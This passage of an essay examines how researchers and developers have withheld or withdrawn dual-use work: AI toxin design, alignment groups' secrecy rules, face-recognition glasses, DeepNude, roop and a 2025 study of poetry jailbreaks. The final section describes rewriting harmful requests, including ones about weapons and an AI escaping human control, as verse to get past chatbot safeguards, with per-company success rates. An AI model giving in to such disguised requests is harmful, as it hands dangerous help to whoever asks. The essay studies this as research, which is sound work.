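Officials took an immediate interest. Ekins says the team was talking to White House offices the same month the article came out. In June 2022 he spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The FBI called, and WRAL TechWire also reports meetings with the CIA, the Department of Defense and the State Department. An organisation that Ekins doesn't name also asked for help assessing the risks an AI model posed in a particular field.

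The effect of all these meetings is harder to judge. Lentzos had hoped the research would be "a useful springboard for policy development", but more than four years later *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* still described the implications for governance as unsettled. A private briefing might have got the researchers some of the same meetings with less publicity, since Spiez Laboratory already had contacts in arms control. But it would have done much less to reach other drug-design companies, the article's main audience. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the article as a "wake-up call" for them.

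The researchers said they would change some of their own practices. Urbina told Chemistry World that he planned to discuss misuse in all his future papers. He had never seen it discussed in a chemistry paper that used machine learning to generate toxic molecules. In their article, the researchers promised to restrict any models the company offered to outsiders. At the time, the company hadn't licensed MegaSyn to anyone. By 2024 it was licensing its own tools for designing molecules, so the promise had become commercially relevant.

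Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues returned to the subject that July in *A teachable moment for dual-use* (2022), and the team later drew up ten recommendations. Ekins came to think that researchers should weigh the benefits and risks before they start, and ask whether to do the work at all. He also wants oversight of research done entirely on computers. The earlier controversies he lists, such as the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, involved making something physical. Rules about dangerous materials give institutions a reason to review such work in advance, but they wouldn't have led anyone to review a program running overnight on an old Mac.

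More recent work has moved from the design software to the data behind it. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026) examines censoring data to make misuse harder, because anyone with a computer and basic coding knowledge can now use machine learning in chemistry. It also notes that language models can answer graduate-level science questions and take on harder tasks when they work as agents, which are programs that carry out several steps by themselves. These points weaken the part of the 2022 criticism that relied on attackers lacking expertise. They affect the rest less, because an attacker still has to obtain controlled ingredients and handle them without being poisoned or caught.

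## Ideas for more capable AI kept private by alignment researchers

Some AI alignment researchers keep ideas private in case somebody uses them to build more powerful AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made most of its research private by default in 2018. In 2019, Buck Shlegeris of MIRI persuaded Connor Leahy not to release his copy of GPT-2. Leahy's company Conjecture published a detailed secrecy policy in 2022. In 2024, Tamsin Leake, the founder of the small alignment organisation Orthogonal, urged alignment researchers to stop publishing ideas about AI altogether. There seems to be no public record of an idea that any of them withheld and somebody else later published, so outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy gained any time, or how much.

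### How safety research could speed up AI

Understanding how an AI system works helps researchers make it do what people want, but the same understanding may help someone else make it more powerful. Alignment researchers call work that makes AI more powerful "capabilities" research, and many worry about contributing to it by accident.

In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares of MIRI (2018) explained the worry with two analogies. Interval arithmetic uses an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, to show how large the rounding error could be. It doesn't make any calculation faster, so its inventor could safely share it with everyone. Probability theory doesn't by itself let anyone build a program that recognises cats in photographs, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, which does. Soares thought a successful theory of alignment could resemble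 either, and that it was very hard to tell in advance which.

When alignment researchers argued about Leake's proposal, one gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as a real example. This training method rewards a model for answers that people prefer, and let OpenAI turn an odd text predictor into a general-purpose product. Others doubted that the example showed much, and one pointed out that the training makes models worse at some things, such as chess. But if the method did speed up AI, nobody could have reversed that afterwards with a patch.

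### MIRI's private-by-default research

Under MIRI's 2018 policy, most results stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decides to release them, usually because they expect a specific safety benefit. This reverses the normal practice of publishing a result unless there is a reason not to.

Soares gave other reasons besides the fear of helping capabilities research. He thought it was very hard to know what might follow from an insight five or ten years later, which called for a delay, possibly a very long one. He also reported that such worries were making MIRI's researchers, himself included, flinch away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. People said they could think more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everybody knew that nothing would leave the room. The policy let researchers tell colleagues about an idea first and decide later whether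 to share it more widely.

His remaining reasons would apply just as well to harmless research. Writing up half-formed ideas takes time, worrying about an audience is distracting, and most machine-learning researchers had no use for MIRI's theories. MIRI's silence is therefore weak evidence of how much hazardous material it had. A group may keep its work private because it doesn't much like writing papers.

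MIRI had been cautious before about individual results, such as logical induction, its method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, recalled that the group "tried paranoidly" to make sure the method wasn't dangerous before releasing it, even though it involved no practical engineering. In 2018 Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers weren't using it. The precaution looks unnecessary so far, although Soares himself thought it could take years to tell whether a precaution was needed.

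Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, get feedback from outsiders, collaborate, and show donors what they were paying for. He said these drawbacks were why MIRI hadn't adopted it years earlier, and that it had become workable partly because money was less tight. Someone working alone would be worse off under such a policy, since MIRI's staff could at least discuss their ideas with each other.

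### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, posted online in July 2022, is the most detailed public attempt to turn this kind of caution into rules. Conjecture expected its alignment research to turn up ways of making AI more powerful, and the policy covered only those, not information that was merely embarrassing. It treated code, techniques and theories for training networks faster as hazardous by default. It also barred staff from revealing that the company was using, or even interested in, a published technique for faster training, because this could draw attention to the technique.

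Conjecture also kept secrets from most of its own staff. If each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping every secret, and one person's lapse doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that nobody leaks is about 74 per cent. At 95 per cent each it falls to 21 per cent, and at 90 per cent to 4 per cent. The company therefore sorted its projects into three levels.

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it up |
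|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Everyone on the project and the company's coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture or another alignment organisation | Everyone on the project agrees to make it public, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already open, and the company assumes it can't take the information back |

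At the start of a project, its leader meets the "infohazard coordinator". This was Leahy, with three named successors. They review the project's scope, what people have already written down about it, who knows about it and who should, and then choose a secrecy level. Any employee can ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy must agree unless he can show that the matter is too complicated to accept immediately. Any project that could conceivably make AI more capable should begin as secret.

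At Conjecture, each secret or private project has an access document, which lists who knows about it and which facts they may share more widely. To let someone new into a secret, a member talks to the project leader and then tells everyone else on the list, who can object. Leahy settles any objection and can veto someone the whole team wants. Staff share information by word of mouth where possible. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including an executive, loses their job, but Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes so that people would report them quickly.

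Under these rules, a single employee can start a secret project, and a single dissenter can then keep it secret indefinitely. One reader noted that ending the secrecy gets harder as more people learn the secret, since all of them have to agree. Another warned that consulting outsiders could delay for months a decision that should take days. The same reader worried that no one else would know all the secrets Leahy knew, so he couldn't discuss the company's whole strategy with anyone.

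Some bias toward secrecy makes sense, because Conjecture can publish a secret later but can't make published information secret again. Even so, the company would probably accumulate secrets no longer worth keeping. Its quarterly reviews were meant to keep the access lists up to date, but nobody had to justify continued secrecy.

Conjecture also acknowledged that secrecy could be lonely. Most of its staff were young immigrants whose social lives revolved around their colleagues, who mostly talked about work. Conjecture considered giving everyone at least one project that wasn't secret, and two employees volunteered as confidants. An independent researcher can easily copy the access document, but would have to find their own coordinator and confidants.

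### Leake's call to stop publishing

In *Orthogonal: A new agent foundations alignment organization* (2023), Leake cited Conjecture's policy as a sensible precedent for sharing within Orthogonal and called unlisted posts a reasonable default for publishing outside it. Leake's fundraising page for Orthogonal has "locked posts" instead of unlisted ones. Leake has also unlisted some personal posts over concerns that people were careless with "exfohazards", information that is harmless for one person to know but dangerous if it spreads.

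The 2024 proposal went much further. Leake saw alignment as a race against capabilities, so an idea should be judged mainly by whether it helps alignment more than capabilities. Many more people work on capabilities, and they have far more money and computing power. Leake also thought that small changes to a safe AI design would make it unsafe. Leake concluded that publishing nearly any idea about AI helps capabilities more than alignment, but made an exception for posts that help people reason better or persuade capabilities researchers to stop.

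Leake also rejected the excuse that an idea is already public, since drawing attention to a little-known idea can still spread it. Trusted researchers could talk privately, but Leake admitted that nobody had built a system for this. Leake suggested that people keep their ideas to themselves until one existed, and said that anyone who found this too difficult could stop thinking about AI and do something else.

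One reply used simple arithmetic to compare publishing with withholding by Leake's measure, the speed of safety research relative to capabilities research. Suppose that ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and that they are equally good at research. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, capabilities research would go about 10 per cent faster. If publishing helped capabilities that much, the ratio would fall to 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent of its starting value. If nobody published and safety research went at half its speed as a result, the ratio would fall to 50 per cent.

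The 50 per cent figure is a guess, but silence comes out worse as long as it slows safety research by more than about 9 per cent. The argument depends more on the assumption that safety researchers' ideas are no more useful to capabilities than anyone else's. A few exceptional ideas could undermine it, and people who think reinforcement learning from human feedback was one will be unconvinced. That would be a good reason to withhold the exceptional ideas, but a weak reason to withhold everything.

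### Christiano's case for sharing

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended a more limited kind of openness. ARC Evals, a team that tests whether AI models could cause catastrophes, had just published some of its work on GPT-4 and Claude but withheld the transcripts and the details of the agents it had built. Christiano thought the team should eventually share much more of this material, including small improvements in agent design that it couldn't easily separate from the test results.

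Christiano's main reason for favoring publication was that people take too few precautions when they underestimate AI. A company that thinks its model is weak won't protect it well from theft, and may wrongly believe that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond largely to what AI can visibly do. Capabilities researchers would learn less from the published results, because they already work with the models every day. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of publishing were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI.

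Christiano also thought that some of the speed-up would later reverse itself. If people neglect language-model agents now, they will find many easy improvements later, when AI is more dangerous and investors are keener. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, and that a day of safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful. On those numbers, the half-day gained later is worth as much as the day lost now. He thought the value of extra time for making policy would grow even faster.

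Christiano had encouraged the creation of ARC Evals, and he acknowledged that it might look suspicious for all his considerations to point the same way. He replied that he had supported the team because he already held these views. His numbers are also guesses, as he said, but the argument about underestimating AI is strong without them, because it is hard for people to prepare for abilities they haven't been told about.

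Christiano was writing mostly about measurements of existing systems, and he strongly discouraged people from trying to make AI safer by improving agents. His argument therefore doesn't show that researchers should publish new training methods. Someone could accept everything he wrote and still keep a faster training method secret under Conjecture's rules, which Christiano had given feedback on.

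### What secrecy does to the people who keep it

Beren Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, at first favoured keeping hazardous ideas secret but changed his mind after seeing how secrecy worked in practice. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), he argues that people who hide an idea never find out whether it is any good. Nobody can tell them that it is old or has an obvious flaw. They often don't test it themselves, because careful experiments are tedious and colleagues may disapprove of capabilities work. They may not search the literature properly, because they see little point in checking the novelty of something they don't intend to use.

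Millidge says that people had often told him about ideas they considered extremely hazardous. When they later shared the details, he recognised ideas that had been in the machine-learning literature for several years, with mixed results. These are one person's recollections, and people may have been more willing to show him their weaker ideas. But there is good reason to expect this mistake, because researchers rarely publish failed experiments. An idea that several doctoral students have tried and abandoned therefore looks the same as one that nobody has thought of.

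Status makes the problem worse, because someone who claims to have a dangerous idea looks both clever and responsible, and nobody can check the claim. Conjecture had written that access to a secret was "by no means a sign of social status". Millidge, without naming any organisation, describes such access becoming a sign of status, and warns that leaders can also cite secret reasons to avoid being questioned. He thinks showing ideas to a small group of trusted insiders only partly helps, because the group would soon have too many requests and most advances come from people outside any such group.

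Millidge would still hide a technique that made training a hundred times faster. For anything less extreme, he thinks people should call an idea an infohazard only if they have strong evidence that it meets four conditions:

- It advances capabilities by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
- It works on real systems at scale.
- The field doesn't already know about it.
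- It has no implications for safety.

The last condition seems too strict. Alignment researchers mostly have ideas about alignment, so nearly all of their ideas would fail it, even one that helped safety slightly and capabilities enormously. Most independent researchers also can't afford to test an idea at scale.

A deeper objection to requiring that the idea already works is that an idea may advance a new kind of technology without improving the existing kind. In a world with aeroplanes but no rockets, the first rocket parts would do nothing impressive, and for years any complete rocket would fly worse than an aeroplane, if it flew at all. Somebody who judged each part by whether it improved aeroplanes would call them all harmless. Similarly, a small advance in understanding how the brain learns might do nothing for today's AI and still bring somebody closer to a much more powerful kind.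 A LessWrong reply to Millidge, in the discussion of *The Problem with Infohazards as a Concept*, adds that a few ideas, such as quantum mechanics or Shannon's information theory, account for much of the progress in their fields. If so, withholding a single idea could matter a great deal.

This is a fair criticism of Millidge's test, but it doesn't give researchers a usable alternative. Almost any idea might contribute to some future advance, though most won't. A better question is whether capabilities researchers are likely to find and publish the same idea anyway. If they are, an alignment researcher can often work on something else and wait, which loses little if the idea was wrong. It also matters who shares the idea, because a famous researcher with working code will get attention, while an unknown blogger will probably be ignored even if they correctly name the next great breakthrough.

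### How long such ideas stay secret

The best available evidence on rediscovery comes from chain of thought, which means having a language model write out intermediate steps before it answers. People didn't try very hard to hide this idea. According to Christiano, several people came up with it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. A single researcher who withheld it would have delayed it by weeks at most, since any of the others could have published it.

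But the idea didn't spread widely at first, which Christiano attributes to limited access to GPT-3 and the technique not yet working very well. A field may therefore start using an idea long after someone finds it. A researcher who shows convincingly that an idea works may change much more than one who quietly mentions it untested, even if neither was the first to think of it.

In Millidge's examples, hiding the ideas did not delay their publication, because other people had published them years earlier. These cases came to light because the ideas were old. If someone had successfully hidden a new and powerful idea, Millidge would have had no published version to compare it with.

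Researchers could easily produce better evidence that they had held back an idea. They could write a dated description of it and publish the description's cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the text that doesn't reveal what the text says. If others published the idea later, the researchers could release the description and prove how long they had held it back. This would also discourage empty boasting, though publishing the hash would reveal that they had a secret.

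### Secrecy when AI does the research

It is hard to tell how far these norms hold in 2026, because there is little public sign of whether Conjecture or Orthogonal still applies its rules. In 2022, one reader asked Conjecture for a follow-up after about six months, and noted the irony that a useful one might leak information.

New alignment groups are still explaining their plans in public. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reports that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the start-up Timaeus have formed a non-profit called Sequent. Sequent's launch post discusses whether automated research can make progress fast enough. This is only weak evidence that secrecy has become less common, because an organisation can announce its strategy and still keep individual results private.

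Leading laboratories' own models now do a growing share of AI research, which weakens the case for keeping some ideas secret and strengthens it for others. A laboratory that can test many more ideas will probably find any particular one sooner, so withholding an idea close to its existing work should delay its discovery by less than it did in 2018. Posting an unusual idea on an obscure blog used to be fairly safe because hardly anybody had time to try it, but automated researchers could read the blog and run the experiment for very little money.

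Soares had written that his worry about theory mattered less if powerful AI was close, because the theory would have little time to influence it. Automation weakens this argument too, since it could reduce the time needed to turn a theory into a working system.

AI also makes it easier to follow Millidge's advice. A researcher can ask a model to search the literature and run a small test before deciding whether an idea is worth hiding, which removes much of the tedium that used to put people off. But if the model runs on a laboratory's servers, the researcher has to send the idea to the laboratory. Conjecture warned its staff in 2022 that Google Docs keeps a history of deleted text. Someone taking the same precaution today would have to run a model on their own computer, and that model would usually be weaker.

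## Recognition and face-editing tools: two held back, two withdrawn after release

In 2023 three Stanford graduate students built PIGEON, a system that guesses where someone took a photograph, and decided not to publish the trained model. A year later two Harvard students built I-XRAY, a pair of glasses that could find a stranger's name and home address, and did not release the code. Two other developers changed their minds only after releasing their programs. In 2019 one took down DeepNude, which turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. In 2023 the other stopped work on roop, which swaps faces in videos. Other people kept sharing copies of both programs.

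These tools are easier to trace than the alignment researchers' private ideas, because people who copy software or build something similar often do so in public.

### A model that guesses where a photograph comes from

GeoGuessr is an online game in which players look at a street scene and guess where in the world it is. In *PIGEON*, Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 400,000 images from 100,000 places in the game. On 5,000 other places, the model named the right country 92 per cent of the time and put 40 per cent of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the right spot, with a median error of 44 kilometres. It also won all six games against one of the world's best players.

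Someone trying to find a particular house would need much better accuracy than this. Only about 5 per cent of PIGEON's guesses fell within a kilometre, and it needed four pictures covering the whole view, not a single holiday photograph. The team's second model, PIGEOTTO, worked from single photographs. It placed between 10 and 15 per cent of them within a kilometre on four standard tests, but fewer than 1 per cent on a fifth, the hardest, which mostly used places missing from its training data. GeoDecoder, an earlier system, placed more photographs within a kilometre on two of the five tests and about as many on the other three.

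PIGEOTTO improved far more on rough location than on precise location. On the hardest test, it got within 750 kilometres 66 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for GeoDecoder. It therefore added little for a burglar with a photograph of a front door. It might be much more useful to an abusive former partner looking for someone who had moved away, since even knowing the right city would narrow the search.

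Haas and colleagues said they withheld the weights of both models because of dual-use risk. They acknowledged that no such system could yet identify streets reliably, but expected the danger to grow as accuracy improved. They released their code "for academic validation". A skilled group could use it to train a similar model, especially since PIGEOTTO's roughly four million photographs came from existing research collections. Most people couldn't do this, so withholding the weights kept the tool from casual users, including most would-be stalkers.

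Withholding PIGEON would do much less to stop a government. In an NPR report carried by Louisville Public Media (2023), Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union worried that governments might check people's photographs for visits to countries on a watchlist. PIGEON's accuracy at identifying countries would suit this purpose well. But governments can pay for their own systems, and Haas and colleagues believed their paper was the first leading one on the subject in five years without military funding.

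Stanley expected the technology to become more powerful whatever the students did. Google already had a feature that recognised about a million landmarks, and it held 220 billion street images that the feature didn't use. Haas and colleagues listed GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model that answers questions about images, among the systems people had already used to locate photographs. They didn't include it in their main comparison, so it is unclear how close it came to PIGEOTTO. OpenAI could improve its ability to locate photographs without copying anything from Stanford. The students could withhold one unusually good model, but they had no influence over how soon a general-purpose model matched it.

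### Glasses that put a name to a face

In September 2024, engineering students AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio posted a video of themselves identifying strangers with I-XRAY. It linked Meta's camera glasses to public records and to PimEyes, a search engine that finds web pages showing a given face. The Star's *Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn’t hard* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that the code took four days to write and that the pair spent most of their time on the video. The glasses took about a minute and a half and worked on about a third of the people the students tried, though the video made them look instant and reliable.

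Nguyen told 404 Media that the project was meant to raise awareness and that they weren't releasing the code (*Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*). In *I-XRAY*, the document published with the video, Nguyen and Ardayfio also declined to list the technologies they had combined, citing "public security and privacy". They invited researchers to write to them for the details, a simple form of gated access.

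The list soon became public, partly because most of the students' document explains how to remove oneself from face search engines and address databases, which meant naming them. The students also described their system to reporters, who published the description. Only the code joining the parts stayed private, and another competent programmer could presumably also write that in a few days. Withholding it still kept a finished tool away from people who couldn't program.

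Unlike the makers of PIGEON, the students could offer people some protection. I-XRAY failed when they tried it on Joseph Cox, a 404 Media reporter who had opted out of PimEyes, according to LISNews' *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds*. Nguyen told Scripps News, in *How two Harvard students created doxing glasses as a ‘tool for good’*, that dozens of people they knew had removed themselves from the databases. That is encouraging, but the number is tiny compared with more than a million views, and friends of the makers are probably unusually willing to follow their advice. Some people also reported that they couldn't remove themselves from one of the address sites. Nguyen and Ardayfio followed only half of their own advice, removing their home addresses but leaving their faces searchable.

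PimEyes blocked the students' accounts and added safeguards. A private report might have led PimEyes to do the same with less publicity, but it would not have prompted anyone to opt out.

Keeping the code private also did not protect the people the students had already tested it on. Kashif Hoda was waiting for a train when Nguyen approached him and asked about his past journalism. He did not learn how Nguyen knew about it until a month later, when a friend saw the video. Hoda told the New York Times that he would have agreed to appear if the students had asked, and that he thought the demonstration was important. Other subjects might have objected. The students had tried to remove identifying details from the video, but 404 Media found that at least one person in it was still easy to identify.

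### Copying from a video

I-XRAY's video raised the same worry as the drug-discovery team's article, since anyone who watched it learned what to build. In Context's *Are face-scanning smart glasses a problem or prophecy?*, Giorgi Gobronidze, the head of PimEyes, similarly accused the students of showing how easily people could misuse available tools. Ardayfio expected people to recreate the glasses and accepted that some might do so for bad purposes.

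He told Scripps News that these would be a very small minority, while the vast majority of viewers could now protect themselves. But many people who can opt out never will. Comparing the sizes of the two groups is also wrong, because one stalker can seriously harm someone who never saw the video, and the viewers who opt out may not include anyone a stalker was looking for.

A better defence is that the idea was old. Meta had made an early prototype of face-recognising glasses and held it back for legal and ethical reasons. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, had worked on similar glasses with the US Air Force in 2022. Anyone with a phone could already photograph a stranger and search for the face by hand. I-XRAY made this faster and harder to notice, since Hoda never saw the small light showing that the glasses were recording. The video probably added a modest risk, but not zero, because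 a would-be stalker is more likely to see a viral clip than to follow Air Force contracts.

The video also led several investors to offer funding, and other people asked to use the glasses for networking. The students turned the investors down and said they did not want to sell the glasses. Biometric Update's *Harvard duo behind facial recognition glasses launching always-on speech recording* reports that by August 2025 the students had left Harvard and founded Halo, a company making glasses that record conversations and display relevant information. A striking demonstration of a withheld tool can bring its makers a lot of attention, which gives other students a reason to make similar demonstrations, including some that would teach viewers something more dangerous.

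Similar glasses kept appearing. In December, Woodward (2025), in *AI glasses spark “RIP privacy” alarm in the Netherlands*, described the Dutch journalist Alexander Klöpping identifying strangers on television with AI glasses. He may have got the idea from I-XRAY or an earlier project.

By then Meta was close to a version of its own. On 4 June 2026 the security researcher Buchodi reported finding a full face-recognition system in the phone app for Meta's glasses (*Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, 2026). Buchodi got it to recognise a face in a test photograph, but found no evidence that it was active for ordinary users. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times, according to WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*, and core parts of the system had been in it since January. Meta removed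 the code a day after WIRED's report (Constantin, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, 2026).

Meta's prototype predates I-XRAY, so the students can't have given the company the idea. Releasing their code wouldn't have helped Meta much either, since the students thought a company that controlled the camera and the database could cut the delay to ten seconds. Meta's fear of bad publicity seems to have affected the public more than the students' decision to withhold their code.

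### DeepNude's one-day reversal

The DeepNude app launched in March 2019, according to Synced's *DeepFake Nudie App Goes Viral, Then Shuts Down* (2019). The free version put watermarks on its pictures, and the paid version cost $50. The news site Motherboard reported on the app on 26 June. The next day its creator, an anonymous programmer who called himself Alberto, said he was shutting it down (Cole, *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*, 2019).

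DeepNude's Twitter account first promised that the app would be back online "in a few days" (CNN, 2019). The closing statement later said that demand had been far higher than expected, and that if 500,000 people used the app, the probability of misuse would be too high.

This reason is odd because DeepNude's ordinary purpose was to make sexual images of women, and nothing in it required their consent. Having more users raises the chance that somebody will misuse a mostly harmless tool, but even DeepNude's first customer could do serious harm with it. Almost any outside adviser, even one who didn't specialize in AI, could probably have spotted the problem in half an hour before the launch.

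In the statement, the developers were more realistic about copies. They expected people to share them and said only that they didn't want to be the ones selling the app. They promised to release no further versions and to refund some customers, and they stopped granting licences, even to activate the paid version, according to Marie Claire's *How was an app used to 'undress' women even created*. They added that getting the program elsewhere would break their website's terms, though this was unlikely to deter anyone already using it to abuse people.

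On 15 July, less than three weeks later, Poynter (2019) reported that the code was still available on a popular code-hosting site. The article also described a 27-year-old woman in Singapore who had found a clothed photograph of herself on a sex forum, altered to make her look naked. Poynter attributed such pictures to the app but didn't say when hers was made. If it was made before the shutdown, her case shows another limit of withdrawal, since taking a program offline doesn't remove the images people have already made with it.

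Motherboard's article got the official version taken down within a day, but it also publicized the program to a huge audience while people could still download it. The creator blamed the rush of demand on press coverage. A developer who waits for public criticism before withdrawing a tool may therefore do so just after the largest wave of downloads.

### Roop and the people who carried on

Roop could put a person's face into a video using only one photograph of them. Its developer, known as s0md3v, published it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 28 May 2023. The developer described it as a hobby project for learning about AI and said better face-swapping software already existed. Roop had measures to block inappropriate content such as nudity.

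That summer, while the developer was on a break, another contributor with permission to change the project added what the developer called a "problematic video" to its documentation. Nobody told the developer for two weeks. In a notice at the top of *Roop*, the project's introductory page, the developer called this a complete breach of trust and gave up the project, saying they had neither the time nor the interest to oversee software "with such ethical issues".

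This was milder than taking DeepNude offline. The developer left the code up with a notice that visitors could still use it but should expect no updates. By May 2025, GitHub users had made 6,742 copies, called forks, in their own accounts, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Roop*, an index entry for the project. Deleting the original wouldn't have removed the forks, though it might have put off some casual users.

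One fork, *roop unleashed*, dates from June 2023, before the developer stopped updating the original. Its maintainer released new versions in August and October, so users who wanted updates could switch to it. By the end of 2024, it had itself been forked 562 times, according to Ecosyste.ms.

A later fork, Deep-Live-Cam, went well beyond the original. It puts a face from a single photograph onto a live webcam picture and follows the user's pose and expressions, so somebody could impersonate another person during a video call. TechSpot says its development began in late 2023, a few months after roop's developer lost interest, and that it went viral in August 2024. One user installed it in five minutes. Biometric Update found the results "remarkably convincing" apart from some trouble with neck size, and cited a report by the identity-checking company Veriff that people often use face swaps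 to make pornography.

It is hard to blame roop for much of this. The programs rely on other people's face-swapping models, which roop's page credits, and somebody would probably have built a simple interface for those models without roop. But roop gave the programs a popular starting point, which its developer couldn't undo by leaving.

Leaving may even have done a little harm. While s0md3v ran the most popular version, its users got whatever safeguards s0md3v chose to maintain. Afterwards, their safeguards depended on whoever ran the fork they switched to. I doubt this would have justified staying.

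### What withdrawal can still do

Developers who withdraw a tool stop fixing faults, adding features, answering questions and taking money for it, and they no longer lend it their name. This can matter a good deal when nobody else wants to maintain the program, because the software it depends on keeps changing and it gradually becomes harder to install. But DeepNude and roop were so popular that other people had an obvious reason to keep them working.

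Withdrawing a tool also shows people that the developer disapproves, but only if the developer says so in the notice. The roop notice originally described the video and mentioned ethical issues. Both were eventually removed, although keeping them would have taken no effort. The version that Ecosyste.ms recorded gives only a lack of interest and time as reasons, so a visitor in 2025 could not have learned from it that there had been an ethical objection.

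The effect of a withdrawal depends mostly on whether the developer still controls the tool. PimEyes could block Nguyen and Ardayfio's accounts, and Meta could remove its recognition code from later versions of its app. Alberto could refuse to sell new licences, but DeepNude ran on its users' own machines.

PIGEON's makers let people play against their model without releasing it. They connected it to a program that played GeoGuessr, and it competed in 458 matches against human players who saw only its guesses. A lone developer could similarly run a risky tool for others and shut it down if something went wrong. This takes money, and the developer has to watch for misuse, but withdrawing the tool later would be much more effective than if people had their own copies.

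Withdrawing a downloadable program is useful only very soon after its release. Developers usually learn how people will misuse a tool by watching them do it, and by then other people have copies. Alberto withdrew his program one day after the critical article, but about three months after launch. Roop's first important fork appeared within about five weeks of publication, before the incident that changed the developer's mind.

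Four cases are too few to show how much of the difference came from timing. The Stanford and Harvard students mainly wanted to demonstrate something, which they could do without releasing their tools, while DeepNude and roop were made for people to use. DeepNude was also much easier to judge than PIGEON, since almost all of its uses were harmful. Even so, when the publicity arrived, the students could still withhold their weights and code.

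## Poems that get past chatbot safeguards, 2025

In November 2025, researchers in Italy reported that leading chatbots often answered harmful requests written as poems. Like the Harvard students with I-XRAY, they publicised what they had done but withheld the working version, in this case the poems, which they considered too dangerous to publish. They also said that almost anyone could write such poems. Most people can write a poem more easily than a program, so it is less clear than with I-XRAY what withholding the work prevented.

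### Twenty poems and 1,200 conversions

Icaro Lab is a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and DexAI, a small company that evaluates AI safety. Its study, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), covered 25 models from nine companies.

The researchers wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each asking for help with something dangerous. Eight were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, six about hacking, and the rest about manipulating people or helping an AI system escape human control. The models gave unsafe answers 62 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to every poem, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none.

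The team then used a language model to turn 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a standard safety test, into verse. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to the original requests and to the verse versions, for six of the nine companies and for all nine combined.

| Company | Original requests | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9 | 72.0 |
| Google | 8.9 | 65.8 |
| Meta | 8.3 | 46.5 |
| xAI | 11.9 | 35.0 |
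| OpenAI | 1.8 | 8.7 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| All nine companies | 8.1 | 43.1 |

Verse made unsafe answers more common in all 12 of the test's categories, so it fits the usual meaning of a universal jailbreak. It was much less effective on some companies' models than on others'. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse, with the rate falling from 2.3 to 0.6 per cent.

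Three of the 25 models also judged every answer, including their own, by majority vote. Five people labelled 600 of the answers, and Bisconti and colleagues report that their judgements mostly agreed with those of the AI judges. An answer counted as unsafe if it contained instructions or useful technical details, or if it simply went along with the request. The paper describes no check of whether the instructions would have worked. The 62 per cent therefore measures how often the safeguards failed, and a criminal would probably have learned something useful much less often.

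The hand-written poems are the weaker half of the evidence, although the headline figure comes from them. The paper doesn't report how often the models answered the same 20 requests in prose, so the effect of the verse is unclear. One caption also labels the poems the "top 20", which may mean that the researchers picked the most effective ones from a larger set. The 1,200 conversions do have a prose comparison, but the paper reports the increase inconsistently, as up to 18 times in one place and up to three times in another. The average increase, based on the paper's own figures, is about five times.

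### What they withheld and whom they told

The only poem in the paper is a harmless one about baking a cake. It shows readers roughly what the others looked like, but nobody can use it to test a safeguard, because no chatbot would refuse to explain how to bake a cake.

The researchers told WIRED (*Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon*, 2025) that the technique was "probably easier than one might think", and gave this as their reason for caution. In The Guardian's *AI Safety Features Can Be Circumvented with Poetry, Research Finds* (2025), Piercosma Bisconti, DexAI's founder, also cited how easy the poems were to replicate. He added that most of the responses were "forbidden by the Geneva convention". This was an exaggeration, since 12 of the 20 poems did not concern weapons of mass destruction.

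Bisconti treated the technique's ease as a reason for secrecy, whereas Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen had used ease as a reason to publish their copy of GPT-2. Bisconti seems to have been thinking about who would use the technique. He told The Guardian that most jailbreaks are so complicated that only safety researchers, hackers and governments attempt them, but anyone could use this one. Both arguments are sound, because more people can misuse an easy technique and it is also harder to keep from them.

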